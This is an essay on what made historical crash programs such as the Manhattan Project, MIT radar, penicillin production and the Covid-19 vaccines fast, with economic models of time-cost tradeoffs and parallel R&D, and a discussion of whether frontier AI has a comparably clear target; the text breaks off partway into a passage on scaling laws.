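# What made past crash programs fast, and whether the same conditions hold for AI

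## Which projects were unusually fast, and how is the time saved measured?

A crash program is a project whose sponsor accepts higher costs and waste to finish sooner. Governments have run such programs mostly in wars and epidemics, when delays lead to deaths. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. American scientists and companies also developed microwave radar and mass-produced penicillin in those years. In 2020, drug companies brought Covid-19 vaccines into use less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

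All four projects have a reputation for finishing in a small fraction of the normal time, and people who want quick progress on other problems often cite them as models. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) lists clean energy and artificial intelligence (AI) among the problems for which others have invoked the wartime research effort. The comparison is useful only if the projects really were fast, by an amount we can estimate, and for reasons that could also apply to AI.

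### Four fast projects

One American agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), was involved in three of the four projects. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later Roosevelt made it part of OSRD, which also covered medicine. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, put OSRD's total spending at $536 million over more than 2,500 contracts. OSRD paid universities and companies to do the research, and because time was short it mostly relied on existing basic science. The wartime projects therefore began with discoveries that had already taken other people years to make.

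**The atomic bomb.** In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. By the following April physicists in Paris had published evidence that each split frees enough neutrons to cause more splits, so a chain reaction, and therefore a bomb, looked possible. The American government formed a uranium committee in 1939 but gave it little money. Roosevelt approved a bigger effort in October 1941. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves in charge, and the project received the government's highest priority rating, which put it ahead of other buyers for scarce materials. The first bomb exploded in a test at Alamogordo, New Mexico, on July 16, 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Japan in August. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost at $1.83 billion and peak employment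 at a little over 125,000 people.

**Microwave radar.** Radar locates ships and aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. Engineers understood the principle before the war, but nobody could generate enough power at very short wavelengths, which allow sharper detection and antennas small enough for aircraft. British scientists solved this problem with the cavity magnetron, and a British mission brought one to the United States in the autumn of 1940. In October Bush's committee decided to found a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which became known as the Radiation Laboratory. Work began on November 10, months before the final contract was signed, and by January 1941 the staff were tracking aircraft over Boston from the roofs of MIT buildings. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to more than 4,000 people. According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD supported over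 100 distinct radar systems, and by 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment.

**Penicillin.** Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but penicillin, the substance it made, was unstable, and others failed to purify it. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began serious work on it at Oxford in 1939 and treated their first patient in early 1941, who died when the supply ran out. Florey went to the United States that summer to look for manufacturers. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mold corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, and companies learned to grow it in deep tanks instead of flasks. Time's *20TH Century Seer* reports that American output through the winter of 1942 was still enough for only about 50 patients.

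Penicillin output then grew very quickly, although one of the standard figures seems to be misdated. Gross and Sampat, relying on James Phinney Baxter's 1946 history of OSRD, put monthly American output at 425 million units in December 1943, 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. (One patient needed roughly a million units.) But the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* gives 21 billion units for all of 1943, an average of 1.75 billion a month, so a December figure of 425 million would mean that production had collapsed by the end of the year. Time's 1944 report *Penicillin Production* put that May's output at 100 billion units, 250 times the level of a year earlier, which implies about 400 million in May 1943. The 425 million figure therefore probably belongs to mid-1943, which would mean that output rose about 1,500-fold in two years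 rather than eighteen months. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar over the same period, and on March 15, 1945, the government let ordinary American pharmacies sell penicillin.

**Covid-19 vaccines.** Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. In May the United States launched Operation Warp Speed, a program that funded and coordinated vaccine development and paid for doses before the trials ended. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes it as explicitly modeled on the Manhattan Project. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later.

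### Time compression

To compare projects as different as these, one needs a measure that does not depend on their size. Time compression is the time a project would otherwise have taken, divided by the time it did take:

time compression = baseline time ÷ actual time

The baseline is an estimate of how long the project would have taken without the crash program. Compression is the baseline divided by the time the project took, so a compression of 4 means that the program did four years' work in one.

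The Covid-19 vaccines are the clearest example. The first American authorization came about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s, and ten years or so is more usual. The Covid-19 vaccines were therefore developed about 4.4 times as fast as the mumps vaccine (48 ÷ 11 months) and about 11 times as fast as usual (120 ÷ 11 months).

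The time saved still depends on which date counts as the finish. The mumps vaccine had a full license after four years, whereas the Covid-19 vaccines of December 2020 had only emergency authorization. The FDA gave the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine full approval in August 2021, about nineteen months after the virus's genetic sequence came out. Measured to that date, the speedup falls to about 2.5 times relative to mumps and 6 times relative to the usual ten years. Full approval is the better endpoint for a like-for-like comparison with older vaccines, but emergency authorization better reflects when people could get the vaccine.

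By definition, the time saved depends on how long the Covid-19 vaccines would have taken without the crash program. Both baselines instead use how long other vaccines took, mostly in years when no epidemic was pressing. Without the program, the pandemic would still have happened and companies would still have hurried. Pfizer paid for its own development work and accepted from Operation Warp Speed only an advance order for doses, worth almost $2 billion. Some of the speedup therefore came from the emergency and from years of earlier research on related coronaviruses, though no one can say exactly how much. The vaccines clearly arrived several times faster than any before them, but it is much less certain that the government program sped them up by a factor of 4 or 11.

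### Why the baseline is the weak point

The time saved on the atomic bomb is far more uncertain, because there was no earlier atomic bomb to compare it with. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, and divides them into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. The government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the three before.

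Choosing a later starting date makes the compression ratio larger. If A is the actual time and S is the time saved, the baseline is A + S, and the compression is (A + S) ÷ A, which equals 1 + S/A. A later start shortens A but leaves S unchanged, since the bomb still arrives the same number of years early, so the ratio rises. The table applies this to two dates on which the bomb might have come without the crash program, July 1950 and July 1955. Both dates are invented, and there is no evidence that either is right.

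| Start of the clock | Time to the July 1945 test | Compression if the baseline date is July 1950 | Compression if the baseline date is July 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1938: discovery of fission | 6 years 7 months | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| October 1941: Roosevelt's approval | 3 years 9 months | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| September 1942: Groves and top priority | 2 years 10 months | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The atomic bomb's compression ranges from under 2 to over 4, depending on the start date used. The 1942 start is fairer for judging a crash program, because only then did the sponsor put speed above cost. The 1938 start is the right one for measuring how quickly a scientific discovery can become a working technology.

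The evidence is mixed on when the bomb would have come without the war. In the spring of 1941 a review committee that included the physicists Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence called for much more work on fission, but expected it to take years to become militarily useful. At least two members of Bush's committee doubted whether scarce physicists should work on uranium at all. Without the war, such doubts might have kept the effort small for a long time. On the other hand, Ord notes that once physicists had heard about fission, three of them or their groups independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week, and that all five major powers of the war started atomic programs. The war also pushed the Americans toward expensive methods. Their engineers gave up on centrifuges for separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs, but after the war small teams got them working with fairly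 minor changes, at about fifty times the efficiency of the other methods. A slower project might have found this cheaper method and needed a smaller industrial effort.

The Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, does not supply the missing baseline because its program was also a crash program. It also had spies inside the American and British programs, and it expanded at once when Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work.

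Radar has the opposite problem, since it has no obvious finish. The Radiation Laboratory had a working set in about two months, but it started with the magnetron, which had already been developed in Britain. Staff spent the first two years mostly on basic advances in microwave technology and moved toward engineering and production in 1943. The project's length depends on whether one counts to the first set, the first useful military equipment or the hundredth system, and no one seems to have seriously estimated how long any of them would have taken in peacetime.

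Whether penicillin was developed quickly depends on the starting date. It took sixteen and a half years to get from Fleming's discovery to American pharmacies, which is not unusually fast, but well under four years from Florey's arrival in the United States in the summer of 1941. Britain offers a rough comparison, since it had the same drug and the same science but, as Florey saw, a chemical industry with no capacity to spare. Penicillin went on general sale there on June 1, 1946, fifteen months later than in the United States. Counting from the summer of 1941, Britain took only about 1.3 times as long as the United States. That ratio surely understates what the American program achieved, because British firms had a wartime effort of their own, and those that opened deep-tank plants used a method that American companies had pioneered.

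Some claims of speed compare rates of work instead of dates. Gross and Sampat quote a historian's judgment that by 1942 research on malaria, another OSRD program, had moved faster in one year than in the previous ten. Taken literally, that is a compression of 10, but a tenfold rise in the pace of research need not produce a usable result nearly ten times sooner. The program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, and its best new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. Soldiers took atabrine, an existing drug, once OSRD's research had settled how to use it safely.

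The next table shows the four cases side by side. Their costs are not comparable because some cover only research and others include factories.

| Project | Start | Finish | Cost | Baseline | How firm the baseline is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | December 1938 (fission) or September 1942 (full commitment) | July 1945, first test | $1.83 billion (Ord) | None agreed | Very weak: no earlier case, and every rival program ran in wartime or its aftermath |
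| Microwave radar | November 1940 | January 1941, first working set; over 100 systems by 1945 | $28 million up to April 1943, and contracts for $104.5 million from January 1943 on (Gross and Sampat) | None | Absent: no single finish, and no peacetime estimate |
| Mass-produced penicillin | Summer 1941 | March 1945, ordinary sale in the United States | About $30 million for plants, nearly three-quarters of it private (Gross and Sampat) | June 1946, general sale in Britain | Weak: Britain had a wartime effort too and borrowed American methods |
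| Covid-19 vaccines | January 2020 | December 2020, emergency authorization | More than $10 billion in US government money | About 4 years (mumps) or about 10 (usual) | Fairly firm as a record of past vaccines, weak as an estimate for this one |

Only the vaccines have a baseline from a series of earlier projects, so any exact figure for the time the other three saved is a guess.

### The six conditions and frontier AI

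Accounts of these projects attribute their speed to six conditions. The sponsor had a clear target, such as building a bomb before the war ended. Managers pursued several technical routes at once, as in May 1942, when OSRD had five methods of making bomb material under way. They also spent with little regard to cost. Officials waived rules that would have slowed the work, for instance by sparing penicillin makers antitrust scrutiny when they cooperated. The projects pooled talent, as the Radiation Laboratory did with physicists from across the country, and the weapons projects worked in secrecy. Failed programs had many of the same features, so it is unclear whether these conditions caused the speed.

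Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the few companies that build them. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China they include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model is a very large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers instead of handwritten rules. In a training run, the company has the network predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and other data, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Later stages train the model on tasks with graded results. A large run keeps many thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months, and engineers measure the processing power it uses, or compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A single run has a start, an end and a cost, so it can be timed much like the building of a factory.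 The field as a whole has no such end point. Several of the companies say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed definition of AGI or test for it.

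## How can money and organization shorten a project?

Several of the six conditions, such as free spending and multiple technical routes, are ways to spend money to save time. Economists who studied American weapons programs analyzed this tradeoff around 1960. In a 1962 book, Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer proposed that anyone who schedules a research and development project has to choose between speed and cost. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) traces the idea to a suggestion the two heard at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

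### The time-cost tradeoff

The time-cost tradeoff is the curve showing how a project's cost changes as its sponsor brings the completion date forward. Very slow projects are expensive because the sponsor pays for offices, equipment and permanent staff every year, so finishing sooner saves money up to a point. Shortening the project past its cheapest schedule raises the total cost, and each month saved costs more than the one before.

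General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest way to develop something was also the cheapest. Scherer argues that Schriever was thinking of the slow end of the time-cost curve, where overheads dominate. If so, a crash program may at first save money by removing delays, and only later spend more to go faster. Time compression includes both effects, because the baseline is usually a project run at an ordinary pace with ordinary delays.

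Past weapons programs that ran late also tended to overspend, but this is only weak support for Schriever. Williamson, writing on defense purchasing, cites a correlation of 0.57 between how far programs departed from their schedules and from their budgets. These departures are mostly surprises, such as an unexpected technical problem that makes a project both later and more expensive. The correlation is therefore little help in estimating what a project would have cost if its managers had planned from the start to finish a year earlier. Nobody can run the same project at two speeds, so the evidence for the curve's shape comes mainly from models.

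How much speed is worth buying depends on what people lose while they wait. Scherer describes the sponsor as choosing the completion date T that makes this difference as large as possible:

∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt (from T to H) − C(T)

Here v(t) is the benefit per unit of time once the product exists, r is the interest rate used to discount later benefits, H is the last date the sponsor cares about, and C(T) is the cost of finishing at T. Finishing a month later loses a month of benefits, so the sponsor should keep speeding up the project until saving another month would cost more than a month of benefits is worth. In a war or an epidemic, v(t) is very large, so it can be worth paying a great deal to finish a few months earlier.

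### More people and overlapping stages

Peck and Scherer identified three ways to save time: assigning more people to a step, overlapping stages, and following parallel routes.

Adding people to a project has diminishing returns. Suppose a team's output rises with the square root of its size. A team four times as large then finishes in half the time but costs twice as much, because four times the people work for half as long. Finishing in a tenth of the time would take a hundred times the people and ten times the money. Real teams will not follow the square root exactly, but finishing faster costs more whenever each new person adds less than the one before.

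Overlapping stages saves time at the risk of having to redo work. Suppose research on a new product takes 12 months and building its factory takes 18, for a total of 30 months in sequence. A sponsor could instead guess the design and start building on the first day. If the guess is right, the factory is ready after 18 months. If the research shows that it was wrong, the builders start again at month 12 and finish at month 30, the same as if they had waited. With an even chance of guessing right, the expected time falls from 30 months to 24. The expected waste is a third of the cost of a factory, because the builders have spent two-thirds of the money by month 12 and lose it half the time.

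In this example the overlapped project never finishes later than the cautious one, but only because the false start does not use up scarce materials or builders. Gross and Sampat describe the atomic bomb program as an extreme case of overlapping. Its managers feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they ran pilot plants while laboratory research was still going on, and they designed and built some of the huge production plants before they had learned from the pilot plants what could go wrong.

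### The gain from parallel routes

Parallel routes help when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose that a single route has a probability p of succeeding in any given period, say a year, and that n routes run side by side, each independent of the others. The chance that they all fail in that period is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The project always uses the current period, and with probability 1 − P it is then back where it started. The expected wait is therefore W = 1 + (1 − P)W, which gives W = 1/P. The expected number of route-periods (one route running for one period) is n × W.

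The table works this out for p = 0.2. The last column shows how much each period saved costs compared with the row above.

| Routes | Chance of success in a period | Expected wait (periods) | Expected cost (route-periods) | Extra cost per period saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 5.0 | – |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.05 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 11.2 | 10.3 |

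Running three routes instead of one shortens the wait by almost three periods and adds little more than one route-period to the cost. Adding seven more routes shortens the wait by less than one period and nearly doubles the cost. The wait can't fall below one period, however many routes the sponsor pays for.

The extra cost is small at first because a project with three routes also stops much sooner. Money is wasted only in the final period, when unnecessary routes are still running. That waste matters less when each route is unlikely to succeed. With p = 0.02, one route takes 50 periods on average and costs 50 route-periods, while ten routes take about 5.5 periods and cost about 55. The sponsor gets the result in about a ninth of the time for 9 percent more money. Parallel routes are therefore the best value when each has a low chance of success, provided the sponsor can afford to run them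 all at once.

All of this assumes that the routes are independent. If they all depend on the same untested idea, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success in each period stays at p however many there are. With p = 0.2, ten such routes still take five periods on average, as a single route does, but they use 50 route-periods instead of 5. If the ten routes succeed or fail together in half of the periods and are independent in the other half, the expected wait is 1.83 periods, which is between the waits for three and four independent routes.

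Approaches pursued within a single organization are often not independent. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, observed that they tend to stay close to what the organization's leading professionals favor, citing the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks to protect missile warheads re-entering the atmosphere. A sponsor who pays for ten teams may therefore gain much less speed than ten independent approaches would provide. This is also a concern for AI companies that all train neural networks of broadly the same kind.

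### When extra routes are worth their cost

The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. His *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommends parallel development when the technical advance is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Under those conditions, a sponsor can learn a lot before spending most of the money. RAND's description of the study adds that a sponsor in a hurry should run more projects in parallel and spend faster on each.

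Scherer reproduces an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and does not know which design to choose. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another 20 months and $50 million, while finishing a poor one takes another 50 months and $100 million. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. If several prototypes are good, the Air Force picks one of them at random, and if none is, it finishes a poor one.

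With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The second prototype pays for itself and saves about seven months, but a third does not pay for itself. The table covers up to five prototypes and a strategy Scherer added, in which the Air Force builds one prototype at a time, drops it if it is poor, and tries at most three.

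| Strategy | Expected time (months) | Expected cost ($ million) | Cost plus $1 million per month taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | 65.7 | 80.4 | 146.1 |
| One prototype | 58.0 | 90.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 50.8 | 88.0 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 46.5 | 90.8 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 43.9 | 96.5 | 140.4 |
| Five at once | 42.3 | 103.9 | 146.2 |

The best number of prototypes depends on the value of time. If a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best. At $3 million a month the best number is four, and at $5 million it is five. The gains shrink quickly, with the second prototype saving 7.2 months, the third 4.3, the fourth 2.6 and the fifth 1.6.

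Scherer objected that Nelson compared parallel routes only with a single route and left out trying designs one after another, which is the slowest option in the table and also the cheapest. Once that option is included, finishing sooner generally costs more, although building two prototypes in parallel is still both faster and cheaper than building one.

In his 1966 paper Scherer examined the general case. He considered a project with a list of possible approaches, each of which takes one period to try and either works or fails. With ten approaches and a 0.2 chance for each, the chance that at least one works is 0.89 whatever the schedule. His formulas give the following times and costs:

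- Trying all ten at once takes one period and costs ten units.
- Trying five in each of two periods takes 1.33 periods on average and costs 6.6 units, because the manager can cancel the second batch if the first succeeds.
- Trying them one at a time takes 4.46 periods and costs 4.46 units.

Cutting the expected time from 4.46 periods to 1.33 costs about 0.7 units for each period saved, but cutting it further to 1 costs another 3.4 units and saves only a third of a period. Scherer showed that expected cost rises at an increasing rate as expected time falls under quite broad assumptions, including when some approaches are more likely to work than others.

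He also found that speed costs more when the sponsor insists on success. Trying every approach at once costs about 1.4 times as much as spreading the same approaches over 25 periods if the sponsor accepts a 50 percent chance of overall success, and 4.3 times as much if the sponsor demands 99 percent. This is a problem for wartime sponsors, who usually want both speed and near certainty.

Trying approaches in sequence also becomes more attractive if researchers learn from failed attempts, because they can use what they learned in later ones. But if successful approaches can differ in quality, there is more reason to run them in parallel, since the sponsor can then pick the best. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) likewise lists better information as a benefit of parallel work, along with keeping options open and insuring against an unsatisfactory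 result.

A sponsor without an emergency usually does best to try some approaches first and others later. In his 2011 paper, Scherer modeled approaches that cost $1,000 each and have a 1 percent chance of working, where a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the approaches are tried in the first year, the most profitable plan uses 108 of them and has a 66 percent chance of success. Spreading the work over two years allows up to 174 approaches and raises the chance to 83 percent. This is substantially more profitable, even though the expected duration rises from 1 year to 1.42. Spreading the work over three or four years adds little more profit. As the annual benefits grow, however, the best plan includes more approaches each year.

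The evidence from real projects is weaker than the models suggest. Drezner (1992), in *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development*, collected information on 287 weapon systems from published accounts and surveyed the managers of 41 American programs. He found few significant differences in duration, schedule slippage or cost growth between programs with and without prototypes. This does not refute Nelson, whose argument concerns competing designs rather than prototypes as such. Managers may also have built prototypes mainly for the riskier programs, which would hide any benefit. Still, these programs do not support the expectation that early testing saves a predictable number of months.

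### The ceiling set by serial steps

Some steps must wait for an earlier one to finish, and extra money or staff barely speeds them up. A trial of a two-dose vaccine cannot give the second dose until the interval between doses has passed, and an AI researcher may need the result of one experiment before designing the next. These steps limit how much a project can be shortened, whatever its budget.

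Suppose the baseline project takes one unit of time, and serial steps make up a share s of it. If a crash program completes everything else k times as fast, the project takes s + (1 − s)/k, and so

time compression = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and compression approaches its upper limit of 1/s. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs that run on many processors at once.

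If serial steps make up 30 percent of the work (s = 0.3), compression cannot exceed about 3.3. Doing the other 70 percent twice as fast gives a compression of only 1.5, ten times as fast gives 2.7, and a hundred times as fast gives just under 3.3. Once the rest runs ten times as fast, the serial steps take up 81 percent of the project's time, so spending more on the rest would help little. Halving the serial steps would raise compression from 2.7 to about 4.5.

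There is also a limit to how much parallel prototypes can shorten Nelson's fighter aircraft project. Even with unlimited prototypes, the Air Force has to spend 20 months building and testing them and another 20 finishing the chosen design. The single-prototype plan takes 58 months, so parallel routes alone cannot achieve a compression of more than 1.45 (58 ÷ 40). To go further, the Air Force would have to shorten or overlap those steps.

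The formula also limits how much of a past project's baseline could have been serial steps. If a project achieved a compression of 4, they made up at most a quarter of it. The Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months, so if ten years was the right baseline, at most 9 percent of that time was impossible to save. More money, overlapping stages, a head start from earlier research or a change in the rules must have been able to save most of the usual schedule for a vaccine.

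### Choosing among the methods

A sponsor has to decide which of these methods suits its problem. Drawing on OSRD's programs, Gross and Sampat suggest asking whether the main obstacle is research or production, how uncertain the solution is, whether the work can be divided, and whether to start production at risk. The table shows how they classify four wartime programs.

| Program | Main obstacle | Routes | Organization of the work | Start of production |
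|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Research and production | One main approach | Concentrated | After development |
| Atomic fission | Research and production | Parallel | Concentrated | At risk |
| Penicillin | Mainly production | Parallel | Mixed | At risk |
| Malaria | Mainly research | Parallel | Spread across many laboratories | After development |

The obstacle depends on what people already know. Penicillin was a known substance, and the difficulty was making enough of it, whereas the malaria program had to find a better drug. When the solution is uncertain, Gross and Sampat recommend pursuing several approaches at once, as in the search for bomb material. They classify radar as a single-approach project because engineers already understood microwave principles and had to refine the equipment.

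Whether to divide work among laboratories depends on how closely its parts must fit together. The components of a radar set must work with one another, so OSRD concentrated the research at MIT. It could still move work on countermeasures against enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard. Chemists and doctors could test malaria compounds in many places at once, as long as someone collected the results and prevented duplication.

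Production at risk makes sense when the need is immediate and factories are slow or expensive to expand later. When private companies pay for the factories, adding a second route can slow the first, an effect the formula above leaves out. OSRD's medical committee supported research on making penicillin chemically while companies were learning to grow it from mold. Companies reportedly invested more slowly in mold-growing plants because the chemical method might have made those plants worthless. Government money or a guaranteed order can reduce this problem by moving the loss from the company to the sponsor.

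Gross and Sampat think their questions apply to many urgent problems, but that OSRD's particular answers may not. Those answers suit cases where the government is the final buyer, controls how people use the result, and can say clearly which technologies it needs.

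## Did the fast projects have a clear target, and does AI have one?

Sponsors of the fast projects could say what they needed, and this clear target is one of the six conditions that supposedly made the work quick. A clear target can include three things. A specification describes what the product must do, precisely enough for engineers to design it. A decisive test shows whether they have succeeded, in a way that even skeptics accept. A known path is earlier science that shows roughly how to build the product. A project can have some of these without the others. For example, researchers know what an HIV vaccine would have to do and how to test one, but after decades of work they still don't know how to make one.

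### The atomic bomb

The specification for the bomb came from physics. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed without causing a split. If each split causes k further splits on average, one split leads to k^n splits n generations later. In a small lump of uranium, most neutrons escape, so k is below 1 and the reaction dies out. Above a certain size, the critical mass, k is greater than 1 and the reaction grows exponentially. With k = 2, a kilogram of uranium splits in about 80 generations, which take roughly a millionth of a second.

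The engineers' task was therefore to obtain enough uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or enough plutonium, and to bring it together fast enough. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 essay by Martin and Halina, describes this problem as complicated but clear. It adds that after the test explosion of July 1945, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. The scientists understood the simpler uranium bomb so well that they never tested a complete one before the attack on Hiroshima.

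Martin and Halina also argue that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the Army took over in 1942. Ord's history mostly supports them on the basic theory, which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch finished within weeks of hearing about fission. But in 1939 physicists did not yet know how to build a bomb, though they had good reason to think one was possible. For two years the American program considered only bombs that used slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more readily. The Americans learned from the British that such a bomb would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. Chemists isolated plutonium only in early 1941, and the plutonium bomb needed a new technique, implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides.

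Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to engineering. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that about 80 percent of the spending went to the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the bomb material, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the center of the scientific work. These shares do not prove that the science was easy, because inexpensive research can still hold up an expensive project. The project had a clear target, but that did not make it predictable. According to Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that the bomb would cost about $400 million, a fifth of the final bill. The project's purpose also changed, from deterring Germany from using a bomb of its own to using one on Japan.

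### The Covid-19 vaccines and radar

The Covid-19 vaccines had to make the immune system recognize the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. Scientists had already identified the spike as the best target while studying the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. By 2017 they had learned to change two of its building blocks so that it keeps the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Other researchers had spent years on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, and in 2005 they found a way to alter it so that it caused less inflammation. Moderna could therefore design its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence.

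In June 2020 the FDA set a numerical threshold for Covid-19 vaccine trials, telling companies that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the rate of disease compared with a placebo. In Pfizer's trial, 8 vaccinated volunteers and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size fell ill, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. The trial ended once enough volunteers had caught the disease, so the epidemic's rapid spread shortened it.

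The companies met this endpoint on schedule, but the pandemic continued. The endpoint covered less than the public wanted to know. The trials showed that the vaccines prevented illness for a few months, but they did not measure how long protection lasted or how well the vaccines stopped people from infecting others.

Radar engineers could work out what they needed from the geometry of antennas. The width of a radar beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, an antenna one meter wide produces a beam of about 7 degrees. At the 1.5-meter wavelength of earlier British airborne sets, the same beam would need an antenna 15 meters wide, which no fighter could carry. The British cavity magnetron, which produced thousands of watts at about 10 centimeters, supplied the missing part in 1940, and the MIT physicists could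 build a complete set around it. They could also test each set by checking whether it detected an aircraft at a useful distance, although radar development as a whole had no defined end point.

### A single customer

In all the wartime programs, one customer, the military, defined the need. Gross and Sampat describe OSRD's priorities as driven by military demand, and Bush recalled that most worthwhile programs began where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. OSRD also sent scientists to the front to see these problems. Its contracts stated the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers. The military could also change its practices to suit new equipment, which made the results easier to put to use.

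Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue in *Technology policy and global warming* (2010) that this arrangement makes the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program bad models for climate policy. The government was effectively the only customer for both, and it paid for a specific technical solution. Clean energy needs many different users around the world, from power companies to dairy farmers, to spend their own money on it. They already have equipment that works, and the first versions of a new technology are usually expensive and unreliable. Companies that sell the old technology also have reason to resist. Mowery and colleagues compare the mainframes of the 1950s with modern desktops, which became cheap and dependable through decades of small improvements, many learned from use. A crash program would deliver a first version and stop before most of the work was done.

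Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) add in *Public R&D and social challenges* that both projects ended when they reached their technical objective, whereas most social problems need long-term programs. They do not reject government programs with a mission, but Mowery and colleagues prefer examples such as American agricultural research, in which state agencies and farmers had considerable influence over what scientists studied.

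Their objection applies more to spreading a technology than to inventing it. The Covid-19 vaccines had billions of potential users, but governments bought the doses and regulators set the test they had to pass, so companies could develop them much as they would for a single customer. Persuading people to take the vaccines was a separate problem.

AI companies build for the public and for themselves. As a general product, AI resembles Mowery and colleagues' description of clean energy, with millions of users who want different things. Martin and Halina compare it to the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal while people disagreed about its form. But AI companies also use their own models to write code and run experiments. In that case the funder, developer and user are the same, as they were for the atomic bomb. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal for this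 internal use, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### The case that AI has no target

The companies working toward AGI do not share a specification for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of AI tests, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed enormous amounts of practice for each job could meet the first definition but not the second, while a system that learned as quickly as a person could meet the second before it had learned most jobs.

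Both definitions are also hard to test. OpenAI's depends on which work counts as economically valuable and how much of it counts as "most", and ARC Prize's covers every skill a human can learn. Martin and Halina point out that researchers who study animal minds have long disagreed about what general intelligence is and how to test for it. They accept that narrower systems, such as chess programs, usually have an obvious standard, often beating the best human. But they argue that the comparison with the Manhattan Project then applies only to one program and its task, not to AI in general.

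They also deny that AI has a known path. Physicists understood the principles behind the bomb, but no one understands the principles behind intelligence, so a crash program for AI would be a much riskier investment. Ord's history includes a diagram of the prerequisites for the bomb, some of them essential and others alternatives, such as uranium-235 or plutonium. No one could draw such a diagram for AGI with any confidence. But Ord drew his in 2022, and a physicist in 1939 would have left out plutonium because no one had discovered it.

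### Scaling laws

The year after Martin and Halina wrote, researchers at OpenAI published a partial answer. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, its training data and the compute used to train it increase. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at Google DeepMind, refined the result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the error L:

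L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

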